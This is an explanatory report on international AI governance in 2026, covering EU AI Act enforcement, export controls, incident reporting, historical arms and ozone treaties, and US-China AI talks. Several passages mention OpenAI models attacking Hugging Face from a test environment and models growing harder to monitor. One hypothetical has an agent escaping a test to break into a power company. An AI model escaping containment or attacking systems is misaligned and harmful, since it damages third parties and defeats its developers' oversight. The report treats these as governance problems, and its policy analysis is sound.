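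The EU's market rules are the most powerful of the four. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can request information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to reduce risks, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Companies must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it can learn about a model before its release.

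These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

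For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, a fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion. Assuming a fifth of that revenue comes from the EU, a one-year ban from the European market would cost it $10 billion in sales. Delaying a new model's European launch by two months would cost about $170 million if the model added 10% to revenue. A company that expects the Commission to use its powers therefore has a good reason to cooperate.

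A company could limit the effect of European rules by launching a model on time at home and two months later in Europe. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it withheld a model from the EU because it found the rules there too unpredictable. Europeans would be safer from the product during the delay, but not from an accident that started in an American data centre. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, and a ban on selling them in Europe would not have stopped the attack.

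### How the EU is enforcing its rules

So far the European Commission has mostly asked questions. It calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps its stronger powers for cases where those discussions fail. It sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Some questions were about how companies stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked what access companies give outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

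The Commission's tone sharpened after the incidents with OpenAI's agents. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It was also looking into reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). It doesn't seem to have fined anyone or recalled a model under these rules.

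An open letter from three campaign groups, which Uuk summarises, asked EU leaders to go further and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Its signatories also pointed to a weakness in the law, whose most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example on how much computing power a company has used.

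That would take more people. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or roughly one for each company that received the first requests. The Commission can also appoint independent experts, and a regulation in force since 10 August sets out how it does so and how companies must give them access to a model (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). Experts from Canada or Singapore might be able to contribute in this way, which would give other signatories a small part in the EU's legal power.

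The EU's rules are harder to enforce against Chinese companies. The Commission can restrict a Chinese chatbot that runs on the company's own computers, but it can't retrieve an open-weight model that thousands of Europeans have already downloaded. A developer that gives its models away also has little European revenue to lose. For companies with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum fine is a flat €15 million.

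The EU worries more about American retaliation than Chinese retaliation. When the Commission fined Google almost €3 billion in an advertising case in September 2025, Trump threatened a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs. A large fine for OpenAI could easily provoke the same response.

The United States could also cut off access to the models. In June 2026, it blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The European AI Forum's *No surprise, no wake-up call* (2026) called this the "reckoning for years of hesitation" and demanded a summit on European independence in AI. The block was brief, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, and there is no sign that it was a response to European rules. But it showed European officials how quickly they could lose models that their companies use to find security flaws. It also made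 a European threat to recall a model less believable, since a recall would cut off European users just as an American ban would.

### Dutch machines, joint tests and incident reports

The Netherlands has a different kind of leverage because ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, needs a licence from the Dutch government to export them. In theory, the government could license exports only to chipmakers whose customers accept outside tests. This condition would reach American AI companies through the factories in Taiwan that make most of their chips.

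In practice, it would be very difficult for the Netherlands to limit the supply of AI chips by restricting export licences for ASML's chipmaking machines. A dispute over licences could disrupt the supply of chips for phones and cars as well as AI, and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence. The machines also contain American parts, which gives the US government its own legal say over where they go. Factories could keep using the machines they already have for years, so new restrictions would take a long time to affect the supply of chips.

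The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, so it has little left to withhold apart from older machines and repairs. It could offer China more machines in return for accepting oversight, but the United States would almost certainly object. China can also retaliate. After the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, in 2025, China blocked exports of the company's chips, and European carmakers soon warned of shortages.

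Smuggling also weakens controls on hardware. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz found that this gap is consistent with smuggling in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. ASML's machines would be much harder to smuggle, because each is the size of a bus and needs regular maintenance by the company's engineers.

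Joint testing is less confrontational. Several signatories, including Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, belong to an international network of AI institutes that the United States helped to found in 2024. Most of these institutes can't force a company to give them access to its models, but they can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without permission. If they found that it helped people make a biological weapon, they could warn governments and companies not to use it, but the model would already have been released.

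American companies keep their best models closed, so an institute outside the EU needs their permission to test the models before release. Companies may prefer one joint test to twenty separate ones, and OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for common standards. The US government could still press companies to give foreign institutes less access. The institutes would then have to rely on the EU's legal right to examine models, or wait until the models were on sale.

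Incident reports are probably the easiest of the four to start with. The AI Act's reporting duty already covers the most powerful models, and *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that companies and governments promised in the Paris Call to share warnings about serious incidents. Victims can report too. If an American AI agent breaks into a Finnish hospital's computers, Finnish investigators can examine the damage and tell Norway and Kenya about it, regardless of the US position on international oversight.

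Sharing information about incidents helps because rare problems are hard to recognise from a single case. Suppose a failure happens about once a year in each of twenty countries. One country alone would wait about a year for its second example, while all twenty together would see a new one about every 18 days. They would still miss incidents that happened inside a company and harmed nobody else, and they might have to leave out commercial secrets. But a government would have little reason to retaliate against countries for sharing information about attacks they had suffered.

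### The case for starting without them

Supporters of an early start often talk about "middle powers". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars disagree about the term, but in AI debates it roughly means advanced economies other than the United States and China. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that these countries increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them.

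The best evidence that a coalition can achieve something without the leading AI states is that companies can follow rules their governments reject. OpenAI and Anthropic have to answer the European Commission's questions even though the United States has signed no agreement requiring this. If they change their safety procedures for Europe, it may be cheaper to use the same procedures everywhere. Customers in Kenya, for example, would then benefit from a European law without any new treaty.

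Supporters also hope that American politics will change. The EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises in a newsletter. Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss AI governance with Congress, though she expected it to take time. In the same newsletter, Uuk mentions a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. A working institution with tested procedures would help if a future US president wanted to join an international effort.

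A serious accident might bring the leading states in sooner. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. Governments that had already agreed on how to test models and report incidents could then offer a plan within days. The United States and China might reject the plan and write their own, but they could still borrow from it.

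The coalition model gives a reason to doubt that the leading AI states would join without a crisis. An outsider that gets a payoff of 4 by staying out has no reason to join for 1.5, however good the members' standards are. In the version with unequal states, the United States loses 25.2 and gains 7.2 from its own restraint, so others would have to offer it something worth 18. The other nine states would together gain 64.8 from American restraint, so they could offer that much and still benefit. But no signatory has offered anything like this, and Trump's objection to foreign authority would be hard to overcome with money or trade.

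### The case for bringing them in first

Others would begin with the two leading states, the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that makes them the first members of a governing council, which other states with power over AI development may join later. It argues that their participation is key to any AI agreement, and that an agreement with few parties can adapt more quickly. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, is more optimistic about what Britain can do as leader of the G20, but also argues that Britain needs both countries on board.

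Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what an agreement is for. The draft treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability, and a single project could build it. An agreement without the leading states can be close to useless for this purpose. Suppose that ten projects each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 65%, and stopping two of the projects reduces it only to 57%. Such an agreement can still be worth having if the aim is to prevent fraud or attacks on hospitals, where each incident does limited damage and stopping a fifth of them prevents about a fifth of the harm.

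Critics also warn that strict rules would drive AI development to countries without them. This is a good argument against rules on training models. A French start-up could move its training to the United States, and France would lose the jobs as well as the oversight. The argument is much weaker against rules on selling models, because a company that moves from Paris to Texas still has to follow the AI Act if it wants European customers. Most frontier development already takes place outside the signatories' territory, so they have relatively little to lose.

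Some researchers want the middle powers to shift the balance of power by building their own frontier models. Uppsala University (2026) describes a choice between dependence on foreign AI and the risk of falling behind, and proposes that mid-sized economies instead pool their computing power, energy, talent and data. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that existing and planned computing power in these countries could be enough to build such models within a few years, though keeping up would probably take much more investment. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

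A shared frontier project would give these countries something to bargain with, and protect them if the United States cut off access again. It would also add another competitor to the race, and in race models from the past decade, adding teams can make a disaster more likely. The project would be easier to defend as a safety measure if its members promised in advance to accept the same tests they want everyone else to accept.

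The EU has passed an AI law and is enforcing it while seeking a global agreement. It can already fine a company that refuses to answer its questions about an incident. Britain will pursue its planned G20 agreement before a law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the United States or China blocks a G20 agreement, Britain could end 2027 with neither an agreement nor a law.

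## What happened when major powers stayed out of earlier agreements

Governments have several times adopted treaties that major powers refused to join. Supporters of an AI coalition can hope that outsiders will change their behaviour anyway, because a treaty can make some conduct shameful or expensive. Treaties on landmines, nuclear weapons and ozone-depleting gases provide decades of evidence on how often this happens.

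### Why good compliance can mislead

States keep most of their treaty promises. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that this is weaker evidence that treaties work than it seems, because states tend to join agreements that ask for what they would do anyway. Suppose 100 states consider banning a weapon that 60 of them have never wanted. If those 60 join and the other 40 stay out, every member complies, but the ban has not changed any state's behavior.

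Downs and his co-authors judged an agreement by its depth, or how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement gives members more reason to cheat, so it needs stronger penalties. In 2005, Jana von Stein found an example of the selection problem. Countries that had promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments did restrict them less, but much of the difference came from which countries had made the promise.

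The same caution applies to outsiders, since a state that stays out of a ban and never uses the weapon may have no need for it. A change in an outsider's behaviour is better evidence of the treaty's influence if it came after the treaty and required the outsider to give something up. The evidence is stronger still if the change lasts through a war or a new government.

### The landmine ban

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on or comes near them, often years after a war has ended. UN talks on banning them stalled in the 1990s because every state had to agree. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa fourteen months later to sign a finished ban, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). In December 1997, 122 countries signed it.

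The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. American governments argued that they still needed mines to defend South Korea, as Abramson (2026) explains in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. The other three have long land borders and said mines had a legitimate use in defending them.

Most of what is known about how countries outside the mine ban treaty behave comes from Landmine Monitor, a yearly report by the campaign that pushed for the ban. The campaign has an interest in showing that the treaty works, but it reports plenty of failures. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists twelve countries outside the treaty that make mines or have not ruled it out, whereas more than fifty countries once made them. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively producing or developing them. China is on the list but isn't known to be producing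 any, and the United States isn't on it.

Open trade in these mines between states has almost disappeared. The only government transfers in the 2025 findings are two from the United States to Ukraine, although Iran also advertised mines for export. The treaty helped by removing most of the world's legal buyers, but it was not the only cause. The United States stopped exporting these mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and Russia, China and India had each announced export limits by 1996.

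The treaty's weakest effect on countries outside it has been on their use of mines. Russia used mines in Chechnya around 2000, and India laid them along its border with Pakistan in 2001 and 2002, so Global Rift is too generous in claiming that even the major holdouts largely avoided using them for years. Russia has also used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports new use by North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, which are also outside the treaty.

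### How American landmine policy changed

The United States' record on landmines is the best evidence that a treaty can influence a state that refuses to join. According to Abramson, between the treaty and 2024 the country transferred no banned mines and used them only once, in an isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002. It had also stopped making them. In 2014 President Barack Obama's administration banned their production and purchase and promised to look for ways to join the treaty. Just Security reported that the administration announced this on the last day of a conference of treaty members in Mozambique, so the treaty probably influenced at least the timing.

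But the policy has changed with almost every president since. In 2020 Donald Trump cancelled Obama's limits on using mines outside Korea, which the White House said could put American forces at "a severe disadvantage". Joe Biden called Trump's policy "reckless" and in 2022 restored the limits and the aim of joining the treaty. Two years later Biden sent mines to Ukraine to slow Russian infantry, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine*, although Ukraine, as a treaty member, had promised never to acquire them.

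Trump's second administration went further in a December 2025 memorandum from the Department of War (2025), the new name for the defence department. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth removed all geographic limits on mines and let regional commanders decide when to use them. He kept one important restriction, which requires American mines to destroy themselves within 30 days and to have a backup that disables them if they don't.

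That restriction comes partly from an older agreement on mines that the United States did join. The agreement requires mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to self-destruct, and American policy extends this requirement to every mine. So the United States kept the limits it had legally accepted, and a little more, but dropped those it had only set for itself. This is some evidence that a modest rule in an agreement a state has joined lasts longer than a strict rule the state follows without joining.

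Even during its years of restraint on mines, the United States may have given up little military advantage. In Afghanistan and Iraq, its forces mostly fought insurgents while patrolling the same roads as civilians, where mines would have endangered their own soldiers. When mines could help against the Russian advance in Ukraine, the United States soon abandoned its restraint.

### Finland and the other members that left

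The treaty has also lost members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. These were the treaty's first withdrawals, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). All five are near Russia and cited the threat to their security. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make new mines. *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026) criticises a Finnish plan to acquire about a million mines, roughly the number Finland destroyed after it joined in 2012.

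Finland later launched the September Call with Norway, and Estonia and Latvia signed it. These governments can support international rules on AI and still abandon a rule when a dangerous neighbour ignores it. But Finland had joined the landmine treaty even though Russia had been outside it from the start, and left only after Russia invaded Ukraine and used mines there on a huge scale.

The treaty doesn't let members withdraw during a war, so Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow this either, but they had no way to make Ukraine comply. ABC News reports that researchers have found Ukraine using mines too. Members expressed only "regret" about the five withdrawals. New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, considered this too weak. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) described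 the public reaction of other members as "relatively muted", and a norm that depends on shame has little effect if governments are reluctant to criticise their friends.

Still, 161 of the 166 members stayed, and Lebanon joined despite its repeated wars with Israel. Members have also destroyed over 55 million mines. Some were obsolete, but a country gives up more by destroying a weapon than by promising not to use it. The treaty therefore changed its members' behaviour, even though it lost the five that came to see the greatest need for mines.

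### The nuclear weapons ban

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans making, having, using or threatening to use these weapons. It took effect in January 2021 and has more than seventy members. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations. The United States, Britain and France said in a joint statement that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it". They argued that the ban ignored the security conditions that made nuclear deterrence necessary.

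The agreement has had no visible effect on arsenals. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the world had 14,935 nuclear warheads in early 2017 and 12,241 in early 2025. The decline came mostly from the United States and Russia dismantling warheads they had already retired, as they had been doing for decades. China's arsenal grew from about 270 warheads to about 600 over the same period, and Britain raised the limit on its own arsenal in 2021. These figures are estimates, since most nuclear-armed states keep their exact numbers secret, but China's increase is too large to be a counting error.

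The selection problem is clearest here because nearly all the members had already promised, under an earlier treaty, not to build nuclear weapons. They comply with the ban by remaining without them.

The ban has had more influence on investment and diplomacy. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, decided in 2018 to sell its investments in companies that make nuclear weapons and mentioned the treaty among its reasons. In 2020 the American government wrote to countries that had ratified the treaty and urged them to withdraw, which suggests it thought the treaty had at least some political effect. But interest among American allies has faded since Russia invaded Ukraine. Germany and Norway sent observers to the members' first two meetings, in 2022 and 2023, but not to the third, in March 2025.

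### How France and China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Two major powers eventually joined the older nuclear agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. These five promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire any.

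France and China stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. France, which guarded its independence from the superpowers, objected that the treaty didn't disarm anyone, but it told the UN in 1968 that it would behave as if it had joined. China called the treaty a superpower plot to keep a nuclear monopoly.

France only partly kept its promise. In the 1970s it sold Iraq a research reactor and agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium, which can be used in bombs. It dropped the Pakistani sale in 1978 under American pressure, and by then was working with other exporters on common limits. Its behaviour therefore changed more than a decade before it joined. China was a more serious problem. American officials concluded that it had given Pakistan a bomb design and highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s.

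France and China decided to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, as the Cold War was ending. After the Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq had found a secret weapons programme, which made the spread of nuclear weapons look more dangerous. France announced its decision in June, leaving China as the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers outside the treaty. China, which was also trying to repair its reputation after killing protesters in Beijing in 1989, announced its decision in August during a visit by the Japanese prime minister. Members were due to decide in 1995 whether to extend the treaty, and both countries would have wanted a vote.

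These pressures could work on France and China because joining required so little of them. They kept their arsenals and gained a recognised status as nuclear powers. India would have had to give up the nuclear option, and it remains outside the treaty, as do Pakistan and Israel. All five countries faced the same treaty and many of the same diplomatic pressures, so the difference in what each would have to give up best explains which of them joined.

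Joining didn't immediately end China's risky exports. In the mid-1990s a Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for machines that enrich uranium. After the United States threatened sanctions, China promised in 1996 not to help nuclear plants that weren't under international inspection. The next year it agreed to start no new nuclear projects with Iran, and the United States then let American companies sell reactor technology to China. China changed its behaviour most when a rival offered something specific in return, although its membership gave the United States a promise to cite.

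### Why joining the Montreal Protocol paid

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 succeeded even though some important countries did not join at first. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, because they destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Members first agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the 1990s, and later to end it almost completely. Every UN member state has since joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty covers.

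Negotiators agreed that the Montreal Protocol would take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. This protected early members from cutting back alone while their competitors carried on. It also meant that the protocol could hardly start without the United States, which used almost a third of the total. When the protocol took effect in January 1989, its members accounted for more than four fifths of consumption.

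They also limited trade with outsiders. Members had to stop importing CFCs from them within a year, and later stopped buying their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Members stopped exporting CFCs to outsiders in 1993. An outsider could avoid these limits without signing if it showed that it was following the rules.

The threshold and the trade limits worked together. Suppose a country outside the protocol exports $100 million of refrigerators a year, and switching to a safer gas would cost it $30 million a year. If members buy a tenth of those exports, staying out costs the country only $10 million a year. If they buy two thirds, it loses about $67 million, so joining is cheaper. Each new member raises the loss for countries still outside, and with it the members-only reward that the simple coalition model leaves out.

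China and India were the most important holdouts. Both expected to make many more refrigerators and objected to paying for damage that richer countries had caused. In 1990 members created a fund to help poorer countries switch. It started with $160 million over three years, and members would add $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Trade limits and money arrived close together, so neither country's decision shows which mattered more. South Korea's decision is more informative because it exported cars and electrical goods, joined in 1992 and didn't rely on the fund. The trade limits were probably its main reason for joining.

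For the United States, by contrast, the protocol wasn't much of a sacrifice. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that cutting CFCs as the protocol required would cost the country $21 billion. The benefits, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be worth about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if everyone did. The United States therefore had good reason to act without a treaty, as Downs and his co-authors would suspect. The treaty's main achievement was to bring in countries like India and South Korea, which had much less reason to cut CFCs on their own.

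### What carries over to AI

| | Landmines | Nuclear weapons | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility of violations | High for use, low for stockpiles | High for tests, lower for warheads | High, through air samples | High for released models, low for unreleased ones |
| Substitutes | Partial | None that nuclear-armed states accept | Good ones within a few years | A tested model can replace an untested one; nothing replaces a more capable one |
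| Production | Cheap and possible almost anywhere | Nine states | A small number of chemical companies | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Pace of the technology | Slow | Slow | Slow | Very fast |

Scientists can detect violations of the Montreal Protocol without entering the country responsible. In 2018 they found that one CFC was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. The next year, a second team traced much of the extra gas to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers. Outsiders can test an AI model once a company releases it, but they have no equivalent of an air sample for unreleased models and training runs. Checking those mostly requires access that governments are reluctant to give. A rule about released models would therefore be easier to verify than a limit on secret development, where verification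 would be more like counting hidden warheads.

Whether AI companies have a substitute depends on what an agreement requires. A company that has to test its model before release can still sell nearly the same product a few weeks later, which is an even easier change than replacing a gas. A limit on how capable models can be would take away something that companies and armies want and can't get another way. The American record on landmines suggests that countries outside the agreement would respect such a limit only while they had little use for the models it banned.

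Frontier AI production is concentrated, as CFC production was, which makes it easier to regulate than landmines. But suppose governments copied the Montreal threshold and required 11 states with two thirds of the world's AI computing power. The rest of the world couldn't reach that threshold without the United States, which has about 72% of recently added computing power. The United States and any ten other countries could reach it without China.

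The same imbalance weakens trade limits. Members of the Montreal Protocol included the biggest CFC producers, so an outsider risked losing its supply as well as its customers. The September Call's signatories mostly buy AI from the countries that stayed out. If they refused American and Chinese models, they would lose the best AI available and have few models of their own to withhold. The protocol's exemption for outsiders that follow the rules is more useful to them. They could let American companies sell models that pass the tests, even if the American government hasn't signed the Call, and refuse only those that fail. The EU's rules for AI models already work much like this.

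If the United States joined, trade limits would become far more powerful, because members could reserve advanced chips and the best models for each other. China would probably see this as an extension of American export controls. This was less of a problem for the landmine and CFC treaties, because neither gave one great power control over what its main rival could buy.

A treaty could instead attract the United States and China by giving them special status, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for the five nuclear powers. For example, they might get permanent seats on a council that sets standards. That would answer China's complaint about rules written without it, but the French and Chinese cases suggest that status is enough only when joining requires very little. Special status would also anger countries like India, which has always called the nuclear bargain discriminatory.

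AI changes faster than any of the older technologies did. France and China took 24 years to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The landmine ban was unusually quick, taking fourteen months from Axworthy's invitation to the signing in Ottawa. In that time, at the rate the UN's scientific panel found, the tasks AI agents can handle would grow between 4 and 11 times. Even at that pace, negotiators would be writing rules for models that companies had already replaced.

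The Montreal Protocol partly solves this by letting members tighten limits on gases it already covers by a two-thirds vote if they fail to agree unanimously. The change binds all members without a new round of ratification. An AI agreement could update its testing thresholds in the same way. But the United States is unlikely to accept changes it hasn't agreed to, given Trump's complaints about international bodies that expand their powers. It would have a veto if each change needed the support of members with two thirds of the world's AI computing power, but that might make joining much less acceptable to China even as it made joining more acceptable to the United States.

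## Talks and pledges outside the joint calls

Norway and Finland launched the September Call without the two leading AI states, the United States and China. Four days later, the United States and China announced their own AI dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The Call had asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, so the two countries agreed to something close to one of its requests, though only with each other. Other governments and companies have since made their own arrangements. These could help bring about wider oversight, but they could also give leaders an excuse to go no further.

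### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both sides put that understanding in writing. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American government, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

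The delegations at the Geneva meeting were also mismatched. The United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because China saw the talks largely as a way to stabilise the whole relationship and the Americans saw them as a way to manage security risks. A government that values talks mainly for the relationship may suspend them when relations worsen, which is when an incident would be most dangerous.

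Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called the two-year gap in talks remarkable given the pace of AI. In July, sources told Reuters that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. The analyst Paul Triolo expected the first meeting to settle only basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Economic officials met in New York just before Xi's state visit to Washington. They discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

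The governments promised less than that in writing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which have three nearly identical sentences on AI. The two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits, set up a channel for incidents and meet again, "by November 2026" in the White House text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese State Council's. The White House also used Trump's term "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed on it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI". In the three sentences, neither government defined an incident, named an office to answer calls or set a time limit for reporting.

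A channel like this would be most useful for accidents that look like attacks. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese electricity company, Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American computers and might reasonably blame the American government. A Tsinghua University expert quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina warned of this kind of mistake. A quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation, but only if the company had already told American officials about the escape and Chinese officials believed their explanation. Chinese officials might doubt it, since a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident. Sharing the agent's logs would make the explanation more convincing, but might also reveal how the agent works.

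A crisis line also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart on a secure line. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two governments also agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, and describes China's one-page statement as light on details.

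### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Xinhua attributed this to Xi alone, and wrote that "the two sides agreed" only about a plan for the wider relationship. It did not mention a session of the new AI dialogue, which was due that month.

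Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump and Xi nevertheless agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Trump gave no details of them.

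The most specific claim came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed always to involve humans in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives a fuller quotation, in which he added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

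| Subject | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | In writing | In writing |
| Incident channel, September | In writing, for "SI incidents" | In writing, for "AI incidents" |
| Guardrails, November | Said aloud by Trump | Xi's call for coordination, in writing |
| Humans in military decisions, November | Said aloud by Bessent | Nothing in Xinhua's account |

Even if Xi did agree to what Bessent described, the wording is vague. A human could be "involved" by approving every strike, or by choosing the type of target in the morning and letting drones do the rest. As Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the ban on autonomy covers only "major" actions, and neither side has explained how it would work. The Lima understanding is narrower but clearer, because it concerns a single decision and both governments published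 it.

The United States tightened its limits on advanced chip sales to China just before the meeting, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new limits would test the improvement in relations. Xi still met Trump, which fits the earlier evidence that China's anger about chips doesn't by itself stop it from discussing safety. The new limits also show how little the talks have done to reduce the rivalry over computing power.

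### The agreement Washington preferred

In mid-November, the American government signed the San Francisco declaration on protecting AI technology and supply chains, the kind of cooperation it prefers. The Financial Times counted eight partners, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), while Sputnik named nine. One partner may have signed late.

The partners plan to identify and protect AI technologies and supply chains exposed to risks involving China. They can therefore cooperate closely without letting anyone examine an American company's models. Britain and Japan had signed the Paris Call days earlier, so they evidently saw no conflict between protecting the technology and asking for outside tests.

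The declaration could still help with safety if its working groups make it harder to steal a model's weights, because fewer people could then run a dangerous model without its developer's safeguards. Any future oversight agreement would also need protection against theft, since testing a company's model achieves less if a thief can run an altered copy. But China can hardly join an effort to protect technology from China, so the declaration is a poor starting point for an agreement between the two leading AI states.

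### What companies promised in Paris

Governments and companies made more detailed promises in the Paris Call on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada published the first list of signatories, with six states, ten companies and four signatories from civil society. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands listed nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It also listed nine companies, without the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

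Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also promised to be able to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. This would cover a case like the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, which a rule about products on sale would not cover. Both companies signed. But the promise applies only to operations within a developer's control, so Mistral wouldn't have to recall an open-weight model that people already run on their own computers.

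The promise of outside testing is vaguer. All the signatories commit to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", overseen by national authorities. But developers agree, in the part about their own duties, to support such evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company that already lets one institute test some of its models could argue that it is doing enough.

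Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers and recognised a need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public collection of testing methods and results. They used weaker wording on serious incidents, recognising the value of sharing information about them and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

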